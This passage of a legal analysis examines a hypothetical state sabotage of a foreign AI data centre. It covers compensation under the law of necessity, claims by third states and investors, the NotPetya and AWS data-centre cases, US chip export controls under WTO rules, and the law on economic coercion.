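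The obligation also revives in part if the emergency partly eases. If State A could give the tenants back their 30,000 accelerators while keeping the other 70,000 idle, it would have to do so.

Article 27 also leaves open whether the acting state must compensate others for "material loss", which is narrower than the damage a wrongdoer must pay for. The International Law Commission explained that without the possibility of compensation, a state could shift the burden of defending its own interests onto "an innocent third State". But the Commission did not say when compensation is due, and left the acting state to agree on that with the states affected.

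Tribunals have disagreed about it. The following rulings are from the United Nations collection of decisions on the article:

- In *CMS* (2005), the tribunal thought that Argentina would have owed compensation even if its plea had succeeded. Otherwise the other party to the treaty, or its investors, would bear the whole cost of Argentina's interests. The tribunal had already rejected the plea, so its decision did not depend on this view.
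- In *LG&E* (2006), the tribunal found no answer in Article 27 and relied on the investment treaty when it left the losses from the crisis with the investors.
- In *Mitchell v. Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2006), a review committee considered an American lawyer's claim that the state had dispossessed him. It said that even if war had excused the state's conduct, the need for compensation might remain, though perhaps for a smaller amount.
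- In *Sempra* (2007), Argentina argued that it could owe compensation only for damage done after the emergency. The tribunal disagreed, though its award did not survive review.

All four disputes were between a state and foreign investors harmed by its emergency. The investors had chosen to do business there and could expect to share some of the country's risks. The tenants in State C's data centre had not chosen to do business in State A, so they have a stronger argument for compensation than the one that failed in *LG&E*. Hungary's acceptance of a duty to compensate its partner in the dam case also supports their claim.

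State A can't discuss compensation with States C and D while it denies the operation. It could offer money without admitting legal liability, as the United States did for the victims after it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999. But the recipients would learn from even a voluntary payment that State A had stopped the accelerators.

### The claims of States C and D

The table sets out what each state could claim in version 1 if one of State A's pleas succeeded against State B.

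| Claimant | Countermeasure | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| State B | Nothing, as long as State A keeps within the conditions | Possibly compensation for material loss |
| State C | Full reparation for the intrusion, if the intrusion breached its rights | If the plea also succeeds against State C, possibly compensation for material loss |
| State D | Full reparation, but only if it can show that State A breached an obligation owed to it | Possibly compensation for material loss, if Article 27 covers a state whose rights State A did not breach |

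State C has the clearest claim, though it depends on the disputed rule of sovereignty. If the intrusion breached that rule, State C is an injured state. It can claim reparation for the harm to the data centre's operator and take countermeasures against State A.

In version 2, State C may have no financial loss, but it would still be entitled to satisfaction, which usually means an acknowledgement of the breach or an apology. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice treated its declaration that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty as sufficient satisfaction. Any compensation owed to State C could be lower if its own negligence had contributed to the injury.

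State D would have to rely on diplomatic protection, in which a state brings a claim on behalf of a national whom another state has wrongfully injured. A company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not claim against Spain for the Belgian shareholders of a company incorporated in Canada. If a parent company from State D rented its accelerators through a subsidiary incorporated in State C, the claim would probably belong to State C.

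A company must usually try the courts of the state it accuses before its government can bring such a claim. The International Law Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection make an exception where the company had no relevant connection with that state. The Commission had in mind people harmed by cross-border pollution, or when a state shoots down an aircraft that strayed off course. The tenants are in much the same position, since they rented computers in State C and may never have dealt with State A.

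State D's main difficulty is identifying an obligation that State A broke. The tenants lost the use of machines in another country, and no general rule forbids a state from causing foreign companies a loss. The court similarly held in *Barcelona Traction* that a state is not responsible for harming a shareholder's interests unless it breaches the shareholder's rights. State D would have a stronger claim if the stoppage had disabled systems on its own soil, because France and the African Union, among others, could regard that as a breach of its sovereignty. A treaty between States A and D might also help.

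State D may get nothing if State A's act was simply unlawful towards State C, but, oddly, it could have a claim if State A successfully pleaded necessity. State D could point to the Commission's commentary on Article 27, which refers to the losses of "any State directly affected" and does not expressly require a breach towards that state. State A would reply that Article 27 deals with the consequences of excusing a breach, so it can't apply to a state whose rights were never at issue. The commentary does not settle which reading is correct.

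Even a good claim may yield nothing, because the tenants can't force their government to bring it. State D might prefer to keep good relations with State A, and no court has automatic jurisdiction over the dispute.

### The tax on Mexican soft drinks

Some treaties let a foreign investor bring its own claim. In 2002 Mexico imposed a 20% tax on soft drinks made with any sweetener other than cane sugar. The tax hurt American companies that supplied Mexican bottlers with high-fructose corn syrup. According to *Tribunal rejects the Defense of Countermeasures* (Whitsitt, 2009), Mexico was already in a dispute with the United States, which it accused of restricting imports of Mexican sugar.

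Three groups of investors brought claims under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and Mexico defended the tax as a countermeasure against the United States. The tribunals disagreed about whether a countermeasure against a state can defeat a claim by that state's investors:

- The tribunal for Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) and Tate & Lyle accepted in 2007 that it can. The majority thought that NAFTA's standards were obligations between states, which investors merely had a right to enforce. Mexico still lost, because the tax did not aim to make the United States comply and was disproportionate.
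- The *Corn Products* tribunal held in 2008 that it cannot. It found that NAFTA gave investors substantive rights of their own, which Mexico could not take away because of something the United States had done.
- The *Cargill* tribunal reached the same conclusion as *Corn Products* in 2009.

Mexico had to pay about $169 million in all, before interest and costs.

The disagreement was about who owned the right. If it belonged to the United States, a valid countermeasure could suspend it, but if it belonged to the investor, the investor was essentially a third party to the dispute, like Portugal in the *Cysne* case. *Revisiting the availability of countermeasures in investment arbitration* describes this second argument. Rovine, one of the ADM arbitrators, argued in *Concurring Opinion of Arthur W. Rovine* that countermeasures can't remove a NAFTA investor's right to legal redress, whether that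 right is its own or derives from its state.

To rely on a countermeasure in *Corn Products*, Mexico also had to prove that the United States had broken international law first. The tribunal had no jurisdiction to decide that because the United States was not a party to the arbitration. State A could face the same problem in proving that State B missed its deadline.

These cases have limited direct application to the sabotage, because an investment treaty normally protects investments that a national of one party makes in the territory of the other. The tenants and State B's company have their interests in State C. They would have a claim against State A only if it had acted against assets in its own territory, for example by freezing the bank account of a subsidiary there. A valid countermeasure could then defeat a claim by State B's company under *ADM*, but not under *Corn Products* and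 *Cargill*, even though the company comes from the state that did wrong.

A tenant from State D might instead sue State C, itself a victim of the sabotage, under an investment treaty between the two countries. Many such treaties require the host state to give investors "full protection and security", which means taking reasonable care to protect them. The tenant would have to show that renting accelerators counts as an investment, which is doubtful for a short lease, and that State C failed to take reasonable care.

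### What $14.4 million leaves out

The $14.4 million that the tenants lose in version 1 is the rent for 7.2 million accelerator-hours, and the operator may refund it. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reports that Amazon suspended billing in the Gulf after drone strikes damaged its data centres there. If State C's operator did the same, the operator would bear the $14.4 million loss and State C would have the claim, but the sum could be recovered only once.

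A refund would not cover the tenants' other losses:

- **Replacement capacity.** If tenants had to rent the same number of hours elsewhere at $3, they would pay an extra $7.2 million.
- **Unfinished work.** Suppose a tenant with 1,000 accelerators was 20 days into a job and had no saved copy. It would lose 480,000 hours of earlier work, worth $960,000, which is twice the value of its ten idle days.
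- **Lost data.** Files that existed only in the data centre might be impossible to recreate at any price.
- **Business losses.** Tenants would still have to pay their staff, might owe penalties to their customers and could lose sales.
- **Losses further down the chain.** A tenant's customers may depend on its service without knowing where the computers are.

International law does not require compensation for every loss that follows from a wrongful act. In *Trail Smelter*, the United States also claimed for businesses that had lost trade because the fumes had made local people poorer. The tribunal rejected this part of the claim as "too indirect, remote, and uncertain to be appraised". Compensation for sabotage would probably cover a cloud tenant's cancelled contracts, but probably not the more remote lost profits of its customers' customers.

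The losses can be far larger than the value of the computing time. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware struck Ukraine and spread within hours to companies around the world. The United States, the United Kingdom and others attributed it to Russian military intelligence, which Russia denied. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and estimated its loss at $250 million to $300 million. The American drug maker Merck reported a loss of about $870 million for 2017 alone. A rough White House estimate of the total damage was about $10 billion.

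Russia and Ukraine were already in armed conflict in 2017, but Denmark and the United States were not parties to it. Several governments condemned Russia publicly, and the United States imposed sanctions. None is known to have brought an international claim for its companies' losses. State D's tenants should therefore not count on diplomatic protection, even if everyone knows who is responsible.

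Many of the victims turned to their insurers instead. Merck claimed $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion in its property policies for hostile or warlike action by a government. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2021 and on appeal in 2023, holding that the exclusion did not cover this kind of cyberattack on a civilian company. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez, which had claimed more than $100 million from Zurich, settled in 2022.

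Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A ten-day stoppage at one data centre would probably not be that serious, but an insurer may use a wider exclusion. Under a wider exclusion, the tenants might lose their cover if it were proved that a government had stopped their accelerators, so they would have an interest in State A's role staying secret.

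### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The clearest recent example of harm to cloud customers comes from a war. On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates. A strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, determines whether such an attack is lawful. Neither necessity under Article 25 nor the rules on countermeasures could justify it.

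The damage spread much as it might in version 1. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and disrupted three large banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that many of the affected companies had no real presence in the Middle East and did not know that their work ran through computers there.

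A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. Some of the harm did not become clear until 15 September, when AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates' zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Most customers had moved in time. AWS had advised them to do so after the first zone was damaged in March (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026).

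Temporarily stopping accelerators would not cause the fire and water damage that these strikes did. But State A could not be sure what its tenants had stored or whether they had backups. A compensation claim settled in the first month could also leave out losses that nobody had discovered yet.

Iran said the data centres supported American military and intelligence work. Under humanitarian law, a data centre can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found no public information on whether these data centres made such a contribution. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, consider the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. They add that bombing a data centre may be unlawful even if some of its users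 are military, because a drone can't hit only the servers those users rent.

This disagreement also affects compensation. Abuwasel thinks private claims against Iran are very unlikely to succeed, and relies on a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables that a British company operated in Cuba. The United States Navy had cut them during the Spanish-American War of 1898. The tribunal held that the United States owed the company nothing, because cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war against communications that served the Spanish authorities. Iran could not rely on that reasoning if its strikes were unlawful, since a state that violates the laws of war must make reparation, however hard it is to collect.

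Abuwasel expects the cloud companies to bear much of the cost instead. He cites a 2017 Dubai ruling against a company that cancelled a charter flight when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. The courts held that the company could not rely on force majeure because it had made the contract during the war and could have foreseen the disruption. An operator in a peaceful State C would have a better excuse, since it had less reason to expect sabotage by a foreign government. If that excuse succeeded, the tenants would bear any losses their insurers refused to cover.

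State A could not use the cable case to avoid paying them. It is not at war with State C or State D, so it could not call the stoppage a legitimate act of war. If it claimed that an armed conflict with State B had begun, it would have to show that the data centre was a military objective, and a commercial training run would not make it one.

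## Are chip export controls a lawful alternative?

Instead of breaking into a data centre, State A could refuse to supply the chips that State B's company needs. A state has no general duty to trade, so refusing is normally retorsion. But most states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules prohibit most export restrictions, so a chip control between two members needs an exception. A broad peacetime control aimed at a rival probably doesn't qualify for one under the reasoning of WTO panels so far. The United States rejects that reasoning, and no panel is known to have ruled on AI chips.

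### What retorsion allows

A state that uses retorsion doesn't have to show that the other state did anything wrong. It also doesn't have to give notice, keep its response proportionate or stop once the other state complies. The International Law Commission's examples of retorsion are embargoes, limits on diplomatic relations and the withdrawal of voluntary aid.

Expelling diplomats is the classic case of retorsion, because a host state may declare a foreign diplomat unwelcome at any time without giving a reason. In December 2016 the United States expelled 35 Russian officials over interference in its presidential election. Spáčil gives an example from 2020, when the European Union responded to WannaCry, NotPetya and another cyber operation by banning six people from travelling to the EU and freezing their assets and those of three companies. State A could also end joint research with State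 B, refuse visas to its engineers or withhold technology.

Each of these measures stops being retorsion if a treaty forbids it. For example, the United States may generally refuse a visa to a foreign official, but its 1947 agreement with the United Nations limits its right to keep out other countries' delegates. After the United States banned trade with Nicaragua in 1985, the International Court of Justice held that a state may end trade relations when it sees fit unless a treaty or another specific obligation prevents it. The court found that the embargo violated the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce.

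Spáčil calls retorsion the least invasive response to a cyber operation and arguably the least effective. Kurosaki objects that sanctions penalize the attacker after the fact but don't protect the asset under attack. That criticism applies less to chip controls than to measures such as expelling an ambassador, because a shortage of accelerators slows a training run.

### American controls since October 2022

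The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment to China. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* notes that, unlike most earlier controls, these were unilateral, targeted one country and covered essentially commercial goods. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

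The controls also cover many goods made abroad. If a factory in Taiwan makes an advanced AI chip with American technology, software or equipment, the seller may need an American licence to ship it to China, even if the chip never enters the United States.

BIS has revised the rules repeatedly:

- In October 2023 it changed its technical threshold to catch chips with fewer capabilities and, to prevent resale, extended licensing to 43 countries (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*).
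- In December 2024 it added 24 types of chip-making equipment, three software tools and high-bandwidth memory, and put about 140 more organisations on its restricted list. Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment* reports that the new rules also covered foreign-made equipment if the supplier knew that it was going to China.
- In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide and controlled the weights of advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it formally rescinded it only in November 2026.

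BIS eased one restriction on chip sales to China after Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200. It agreed to consider applications for that chip and similar ones case by case (BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)). The rule published in the Federal Register, among other conditions, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States and requires the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

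Other changes have made the controls stricter. According to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), BIS said in May 2026 that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it is located, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the controls by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. It could still rent computing power from someone else's data centre. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power.

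BIS restricted this access on 19 November 2026 in an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems. It also requires licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

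The rule can apply to chips that a data centre already has. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator that later wants to rent enough computing power to a Chinese company must get authorisation first. Mint reports that operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or stop serving them.

A control on the use of installed chips might let State A stop a run that is already under way. If the chips depended on State A's technology, State A could order the operator in State C to stop serving State B's company. If the 70,000 accelerators performed like H100s, the run would be about 92 times the American threshold. But a 90-day grace period starting on day 60 would end on day 150, long after the run finished, so State A would have to set a much shorter deadline and rely on the operator to obey.

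### Objections from other countries

A control on goods abroad could be retorsion against State B and still violate the rights of State C. States may regulate their own territory and nationals, but a chip in State C that belongs to a local company falls into neither category. The United States argues that the American technology inside the chip is a sufficient connection.

European governments rejected a similar argument in 1982. The Reagan administration had extended its controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American technology under licence. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and a Dutch court ordered one of these subsidiaries to deliver its goods despite the controls. The United States lifted the controls that November.

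Whether the controls are lawful depends partly on how they are enforced. Mint reports that an operator which breaks the November 2026 rule risks fines, criminal charges or a place on a trade blacklist. Blacklisting mainly stops American companies from supplying the operator, which resembles an ordinary refusal to sell. Fining or prosecuting a foreign company for something it did entirely abroad is harder to defend.

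### China's controls on minerals

China has also used export controls. In December 2024, it responded to wider American chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain superhard materials to the United States and tightening reviews of graphite exports. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites a US Geological Survey estimate that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chip makers need.

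China suspended that ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, and has extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. A separate ban on exports to American military users, or for military purposes, remains in force, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

Rare earths have a similar history. China imposed controls on seven of these elements in April 2025 (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026) and added more that October. The October rules also covered some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States controls foreign-made chips. China has suspended the October rules until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

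After the American rule of November 2026, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened "countermeasures" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Governments use that word loosely, and if China responds with something it is already legally free to do, the response will be retorsion.

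### The ban on export restrictions

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) contains the WTO's main rules on trade in goods. Article XI prohibits members from restricting exports to one another, including through export licences, except by duties, taxes or other charges. Slow licensing can also break this rule. In 1988 a GATT panel found against Japan partly because it took up to three months to license semiconductor exports. Article I also requires members to treat exports to all other members alike, and a control aimed at one country treats them differently.

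In 2014, China lost a case under Article XI over its export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. It defended the quotas as conservation measures and did not invoke national security.

Article XI permits temporary export limits to relieve critical shortages of essential products at home. This exception could cover a rule that reserves scarce chips for domestic customers, which is part of the purpose of BIS's conditions for H200 sales. It would not cover a control meant to keep a rival behind. If States A and B are both WTO members, State A's chip controls therefore breach the GATT unless another exception applies.

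### The security exception, limb by limb

Article XXI contains the security exception:

- Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. State A could use it to protect its spies, but not to justify the control itself.
- Paragraph (b)(i) covers action relating to fissionable materials, such as uranium. Officials do worry about supercomputers that simulate nuclear weapons, but an AI accelerator is not a nuclear material.
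- Paragraph (b)(ii) covers the arms trade, and trade in other goods "directly or indirectly" for the purpose of supplying a military establishment.
- Paragraph (b)(iii) covers action in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".
- Paragraph (c) covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace, such as carrying out an embargo ordered by the Security Council.

All three limbs of paragraph (b) apply to action that the member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests".

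The military limb most easily covers narrow controls, such as China's ban on sales to American military users or an American refusal to license chips for a Chinese army laboratory. The word "indirectly" might extend it to a company that trains models for both civilian and military customers, but extending it to every large purchase by every company in a country is much harder, since most of that trade is commercial. State A could rely on this limb if State B's armed forces had commissioned the model, but otherwise it would have to rely on the existence of an emergency.

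### Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit

*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first WTO panel ruling on the security exception. From 2014, Russia restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods through its territory to countries such as Kazakhstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that the panel had no power to examine the restrictions because the exception left the matter entirely to Russia's own judgment.

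The panel disagreed and divided the judgment between itself and the member:

1. **The emergency.** The panel decides whether there was a war or an emergency, and whether the member acted during it. It described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough unless they give rise to interests in defence or in law and order.
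2. **The interest.** The member chooses its essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and may not relabel a commercial interest as a security one. Essential interests concern a state's basic functions, such as protecting its territory and people from external threats. The less the emergency resembles war, the more precisely the member must explain its interest.
3. **The connection.** The panel asks only whether the measure could plausibly protect that interest.
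4. **Necessity.** The member alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

The panel ruled for Russia. It found that Russia's relations with Ukraine had been in an emergency since 2014, and noted that the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict there. Russia had described its interests only vaguely, but the panel considered that sufficient in a situation so close to war.

This test is far easier to meet than Article 25, because a WTO member in a real emergency can lawfully restrict trade more than necessary. State A's main difficulty would be showing that an emergency exists. A genuine fear that a company may lose control of its model is a security concern, but it does not by itself create an emergency between states. Fear of a rival's dominance is closer to the political and economic differences that the panel excluded, although a threat to use the model against State A would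 raise a defence interest.

### The later panels

*Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) shows that a WTO member can prove an emergency and still lose part of its case. Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017. It did not prosecute beoutQ, a pirate broadcaster that was copying the programmes of the Qatari company beIN, and it did not allow beIN to hire Saudi lawyers.

The panel applied the same four steps to the matching exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. It accepted that keeping Qatari companies from dealing with Saudi lawyers could plausibly serve a policy of ending all contact with Qatar, but found that tolerating piracy could not, because prosecuting beoutQ would not have required such contact and the piracy also harmed rights holders in other countries.

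In December 2022 the United States lost two sets of cases. In the first, China, Norway and other countries had challenged its 2018 duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. The United States argued that worldwide overproduction was harming industries it considered vital for defence. The panels held that an emergency must be comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and that overproduction was not.

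The second dispute concerned a US rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry the label "China". The United States justified the rule by the loss of freedom in Hong Kong. That panel required a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations, and found that the two sides were still cooperating in too many areas to meet that standard.

| Case | Did the panel find an emergency? | Was the measure excused? | What happened to the report |
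|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's transit restrictions (2019) | Yes, because of the conflict with Ukraine | Yes | WTO members adopted it |
| Saudi Arabia and Qatar (2020) | Yes, because Saudi Arabia had cut all ties | In part | Saudi Arabia appealed, and the dispute later ended without adoption |
| US steel and aluminium duties (2022) | No | No | The United States appealed |
| US origin marking (2022) | No | No | The United States appealed |

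The Hong Kong ruling is a particular problem for American chip controls. VOA reports that Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in December 2026 for the fourth time that year. Their governments also have a trade truce and have agreed to hold talks on AI. Relations do not appear to have broken down, but the earlier phrase "heightened tension or crisis" is broad enough to give the United States an argument, particularly if a dispute over Taiwan worsened.

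The United States could probably pass the plausibility test, since AI can help with weapons and hacking, but China would question its good faith. Trump said the US government would take 25% of the proceeds from H200 sales. In November 2025, as part of the trade truce, the United States also suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Federal Register (2025)). China could argue that a government doesn't sell or bargain away something essential to its security. The United States could answer that it still withholds its best chips, and that a member may accept some risk in exchange for other benefits.

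### The American view

The United States maintains that Article XXI(b) is wholly self-judging. It reads the words "which it considers" as governing everything that follows, so the member also decides whether there is an emergency. On this view, a panel should only record that the member has invoked the exception. The panels replied that listing three situations would be pointless if a member could declare that one of them existed.

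The history partly supports each side. During the 1947 negotiations, an American delegate warned against an exception so broad that it would protect "measures which really have a commercial purpose". Two years later, Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls, and the other GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one, with three abstentions. One delegate said that every country must be the judge in the last resort of its own security. That vote is the closest precedent for the chip controls, but the members voted early in the Cold War and did not issue a reasoned judgment.

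In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice held that it could review the security exception in the 1956 treaty because that clause, unlike Article XXI of the GATT, did not refer to what a party "considers necessary". This suggests that the GATT leaves more to the member's judgment, but it does not show how much more. The panels' reading, that the member judges necessity and the panel judges whether there is an emergency, seems better because it gives effect to both parts of the text.

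### China's complaint and the missing appeal judges

China challenged the US chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022 (case DS615). *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, on the website of the US Trade Representative (USTR), lists China's claims under the agreements on goods, services, investment measures and intellectual property. When Taiwan asked to join the talks in January 2023, USTR repeated in its reply that national security is not a matter for WTO dispute settlement.

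The case was still marked as pending in January 2026. A complainant can ask for a panel after 60 days of unsuccessful talks, but no panel appears to have begun work on this case. China may have decided that a victory would be worth little. It might also want to avoid a precedent that other countries could use against its mineral controls.

A victory at the WTO would achieve little because the losing government can block the ruling by appealing. Members can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and the WTO's Appellate Body can't hear appeals. The United States blocked new appointments to it, and the WTO's annual report for 2022 recorded that all seven seats were vacant. The United States used an appeal to block a ruling in February 2026, after China won a case about American tax credits for clean energy (SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026)).

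An appeal of this kind leaves the dispute without a final ruling, so the WTO can't authorise retaliation, but it does not make the measure lawful. China is more exposed because, unlike the United States, it has joined the European Union and Japan in an arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between members. A European case against China's mineral controls could therefore end in a binding ruling.

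### Cutting off cloud computing

Renting out an accelerator is a service, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) governs it. The GATS security exception, Article XIV *bis*, closely follows the GATT's. Its military limb refers to services that supply a military establishment, and its emergency limb uses the same words as the GATT's. Members must also inform the WTO's services council as fully as possible of measures taken under either limb.

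State A might not need the exception, because the GATS has no general ban on export restrictions. It mainly protects foreign services and their suppliers, not foreign customers. If State A told its own cloud companies not to serve State B's company, that would probably be retorsion.

The American rule of November 2026 is more complicated because it uses a licence for goods to control a service provided by someone else. China could challenge the refusal of chips under Article XI of the GATT. Malaysia could argue under the GATS that the rule treats its data centres worse than those of countries the rule does not cover.

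### Retorsion, exception or breach

State A might also call its controls a countermeasure if State B has missed the treaty deadline for its risk assessment. A public, reversible refusal to sell would meet the conditions for a countermeasure far more easily than sabotage would. But a WTO panel might not accept this defence. In 2006 the Appellate Body rejected a similar defence of Mexico's soft-drink tax, partly because accepting it would have meant deciding whether the United States had broken NAFTA. If State B had instead broken WTO rules, State A would need WTO authorisation before it retaliated.

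| Assumption | Chip controls against State B |
|---|---|
| State A or State B is outside the WTO, and no other treaty protects the trade | Retorsion |
| Both are members, and the controls cover only military users | Probably covered by the military limb |
| Both are members, and they are at war or have cut all ties | Probably covered by the emergency limb |
| Both are members and rivals with working relations, and the controls cover commercial buyers | Probably an unexcused breach, on the panels' reasoning |
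| The same facts, but Article XXI is wholly self-judging | Covered once State A invokes it |
| State A only stops its own companies from renting out computing power | Probably retorsion |

The fourth row comes closest to the present relationship between the United States and China. On that basis, the broadest American controls are probably unlawful towards China, and China's general ban on mineral exports to the United States would probably be unlawful too if it took effect again. Both countries' narrower controls on military users are probably lawful.

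A government that insists its chip controls are lawful, as the United States does, has a lawful alternative to sabotage, so to plead necessity it must show that the controls would not have worked. It could avoid that burden by admitting that the controls breach the GATT, but it would then have to justify both the controls and the sabotage.

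## When does lawful pressure become prohibited intervention?

A chip control that breaks no trade rule could still be unlawful if State A uses it to coerce State B over a matter that B has the right to decide for itself. Governments have disagreed for decades about whether economic pressure alone can amount to prohibited intervention. The disputed measures fall between refusing to sell chips, which almost certainly isn't prohibited intervention, and threatening sabotage, which almost certainly is.

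### Nicaragua's sugar

In the early 1980s the United States stopped economic aid to Nicaragua and cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90%. On 1 May 1985 it added a trade embargo. Nicaragua conceded that some of these steps were lawful in themselves, but argued that together they systematically violated the principle of non-intervention. In paragraph 245 of *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice rejected the argument in one sentence and gave no reasons.

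The court probably accepted that the United States wanted to change Nicaragua's policies. It quoted a report President Reagan sent to Congress three weeks before the embargo, which said that American policy had "consistently sought to achieve changes in Nicaraguan government policy and behavior". It also found that the United States meant to coerce Nicaragua by supporting the contra rebels. The judges therefore probably did not regard the economic measures themselves as coercive.

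The court referred only to "such action on the economic plane as is here complained of". Nicaragua had lost one important customer but could still trade with other countries, so a state under much heavier pressure could argue that the ruling doesn't cover its case.

### The General Assembly's texts

The main text on the other side is the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in October 1970. Under it, no state may use or encourage economic measures to coerce another into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the court treated states' support for the declaration as evidence of customary law, though only "with all due caution". It also quoted a similar 1972 resolution of the Organization of American States.

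The court therefore relied on texts that condemn economic coercion but rejected a claim based on an embargo. These positions are compatible if economic measures can be coercive but this embargo was not. That leaves open what counts as coercion, and *On Coercion in International Law* (2019) finds that neither courts nor scholars have settled on a definition.

Since then the General Assembly has repeatedly condemned "unilateral coercive measures", a term that covers most sanctions a state imposes without the Security Council's approval. In June 2025 it voted 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to proclaim an annual day against them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*. In November 2025 one of its committees voted 123 to 15, with 39 abstentions, to adopt a text on economic coercion against developing countries.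 Iraq had proposed the text on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, according to United Nations records.

China and other targeted states regard such measures as unlawful. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate who introduced the June resolution said that the Non-Aligned Movement, the Group of 77 and China had "consistently and unequivocally rejected these policies". But China banned mineral exports to the United States in 2024, so it evidently thinks some economic pressure is permissible.

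These votes are weaker evidence of custom than the 1970 declaration. No state voted against the declaration, but many of the governments that most often impose sanctions oppose the later resolutions and maintain that their own measures are lawful. A customary rule against all economic pressure would need general acceptance, and these governments do not accept one. Still, the resolutions make it harder to claim that states have agreed to permit every form of economic pressure.

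### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

EU governments opposed the June 2025 resolution, but the EU had already accepted in 2023 that economic coercion can be unlawful. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*, describes the 1970 declaration's ban on coercive economic measures as customary law that binds other countries in their dealings with the EU.

Under the regulation, a country commits economic coercion when it interferes in the legitimate sovereign choices of the EU or a member state by applying or threatening measures affecting trade or investment to make it adopt, change or abandon a particular act. If State A refused to sell chips merely to slow an EU member's AI industry, the refusal would probably not qualify, because State A would not be seeking any particular act from that member's government.

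The European Union weighs five factors when it decides whether a measure is coercive:

- how intense, severe, frequent, broad and long-lasting the measure is, and how much pressure it creates;
- whether the country has a pattern of interfering in this way, including against other countries;
- how far the measure intrudes on matters within the EU's or the member state's sovereignty;
- whether the country has a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised;
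- whether it first made serious attempts, in good faith, to settle the matter through international coordination or adjudication.

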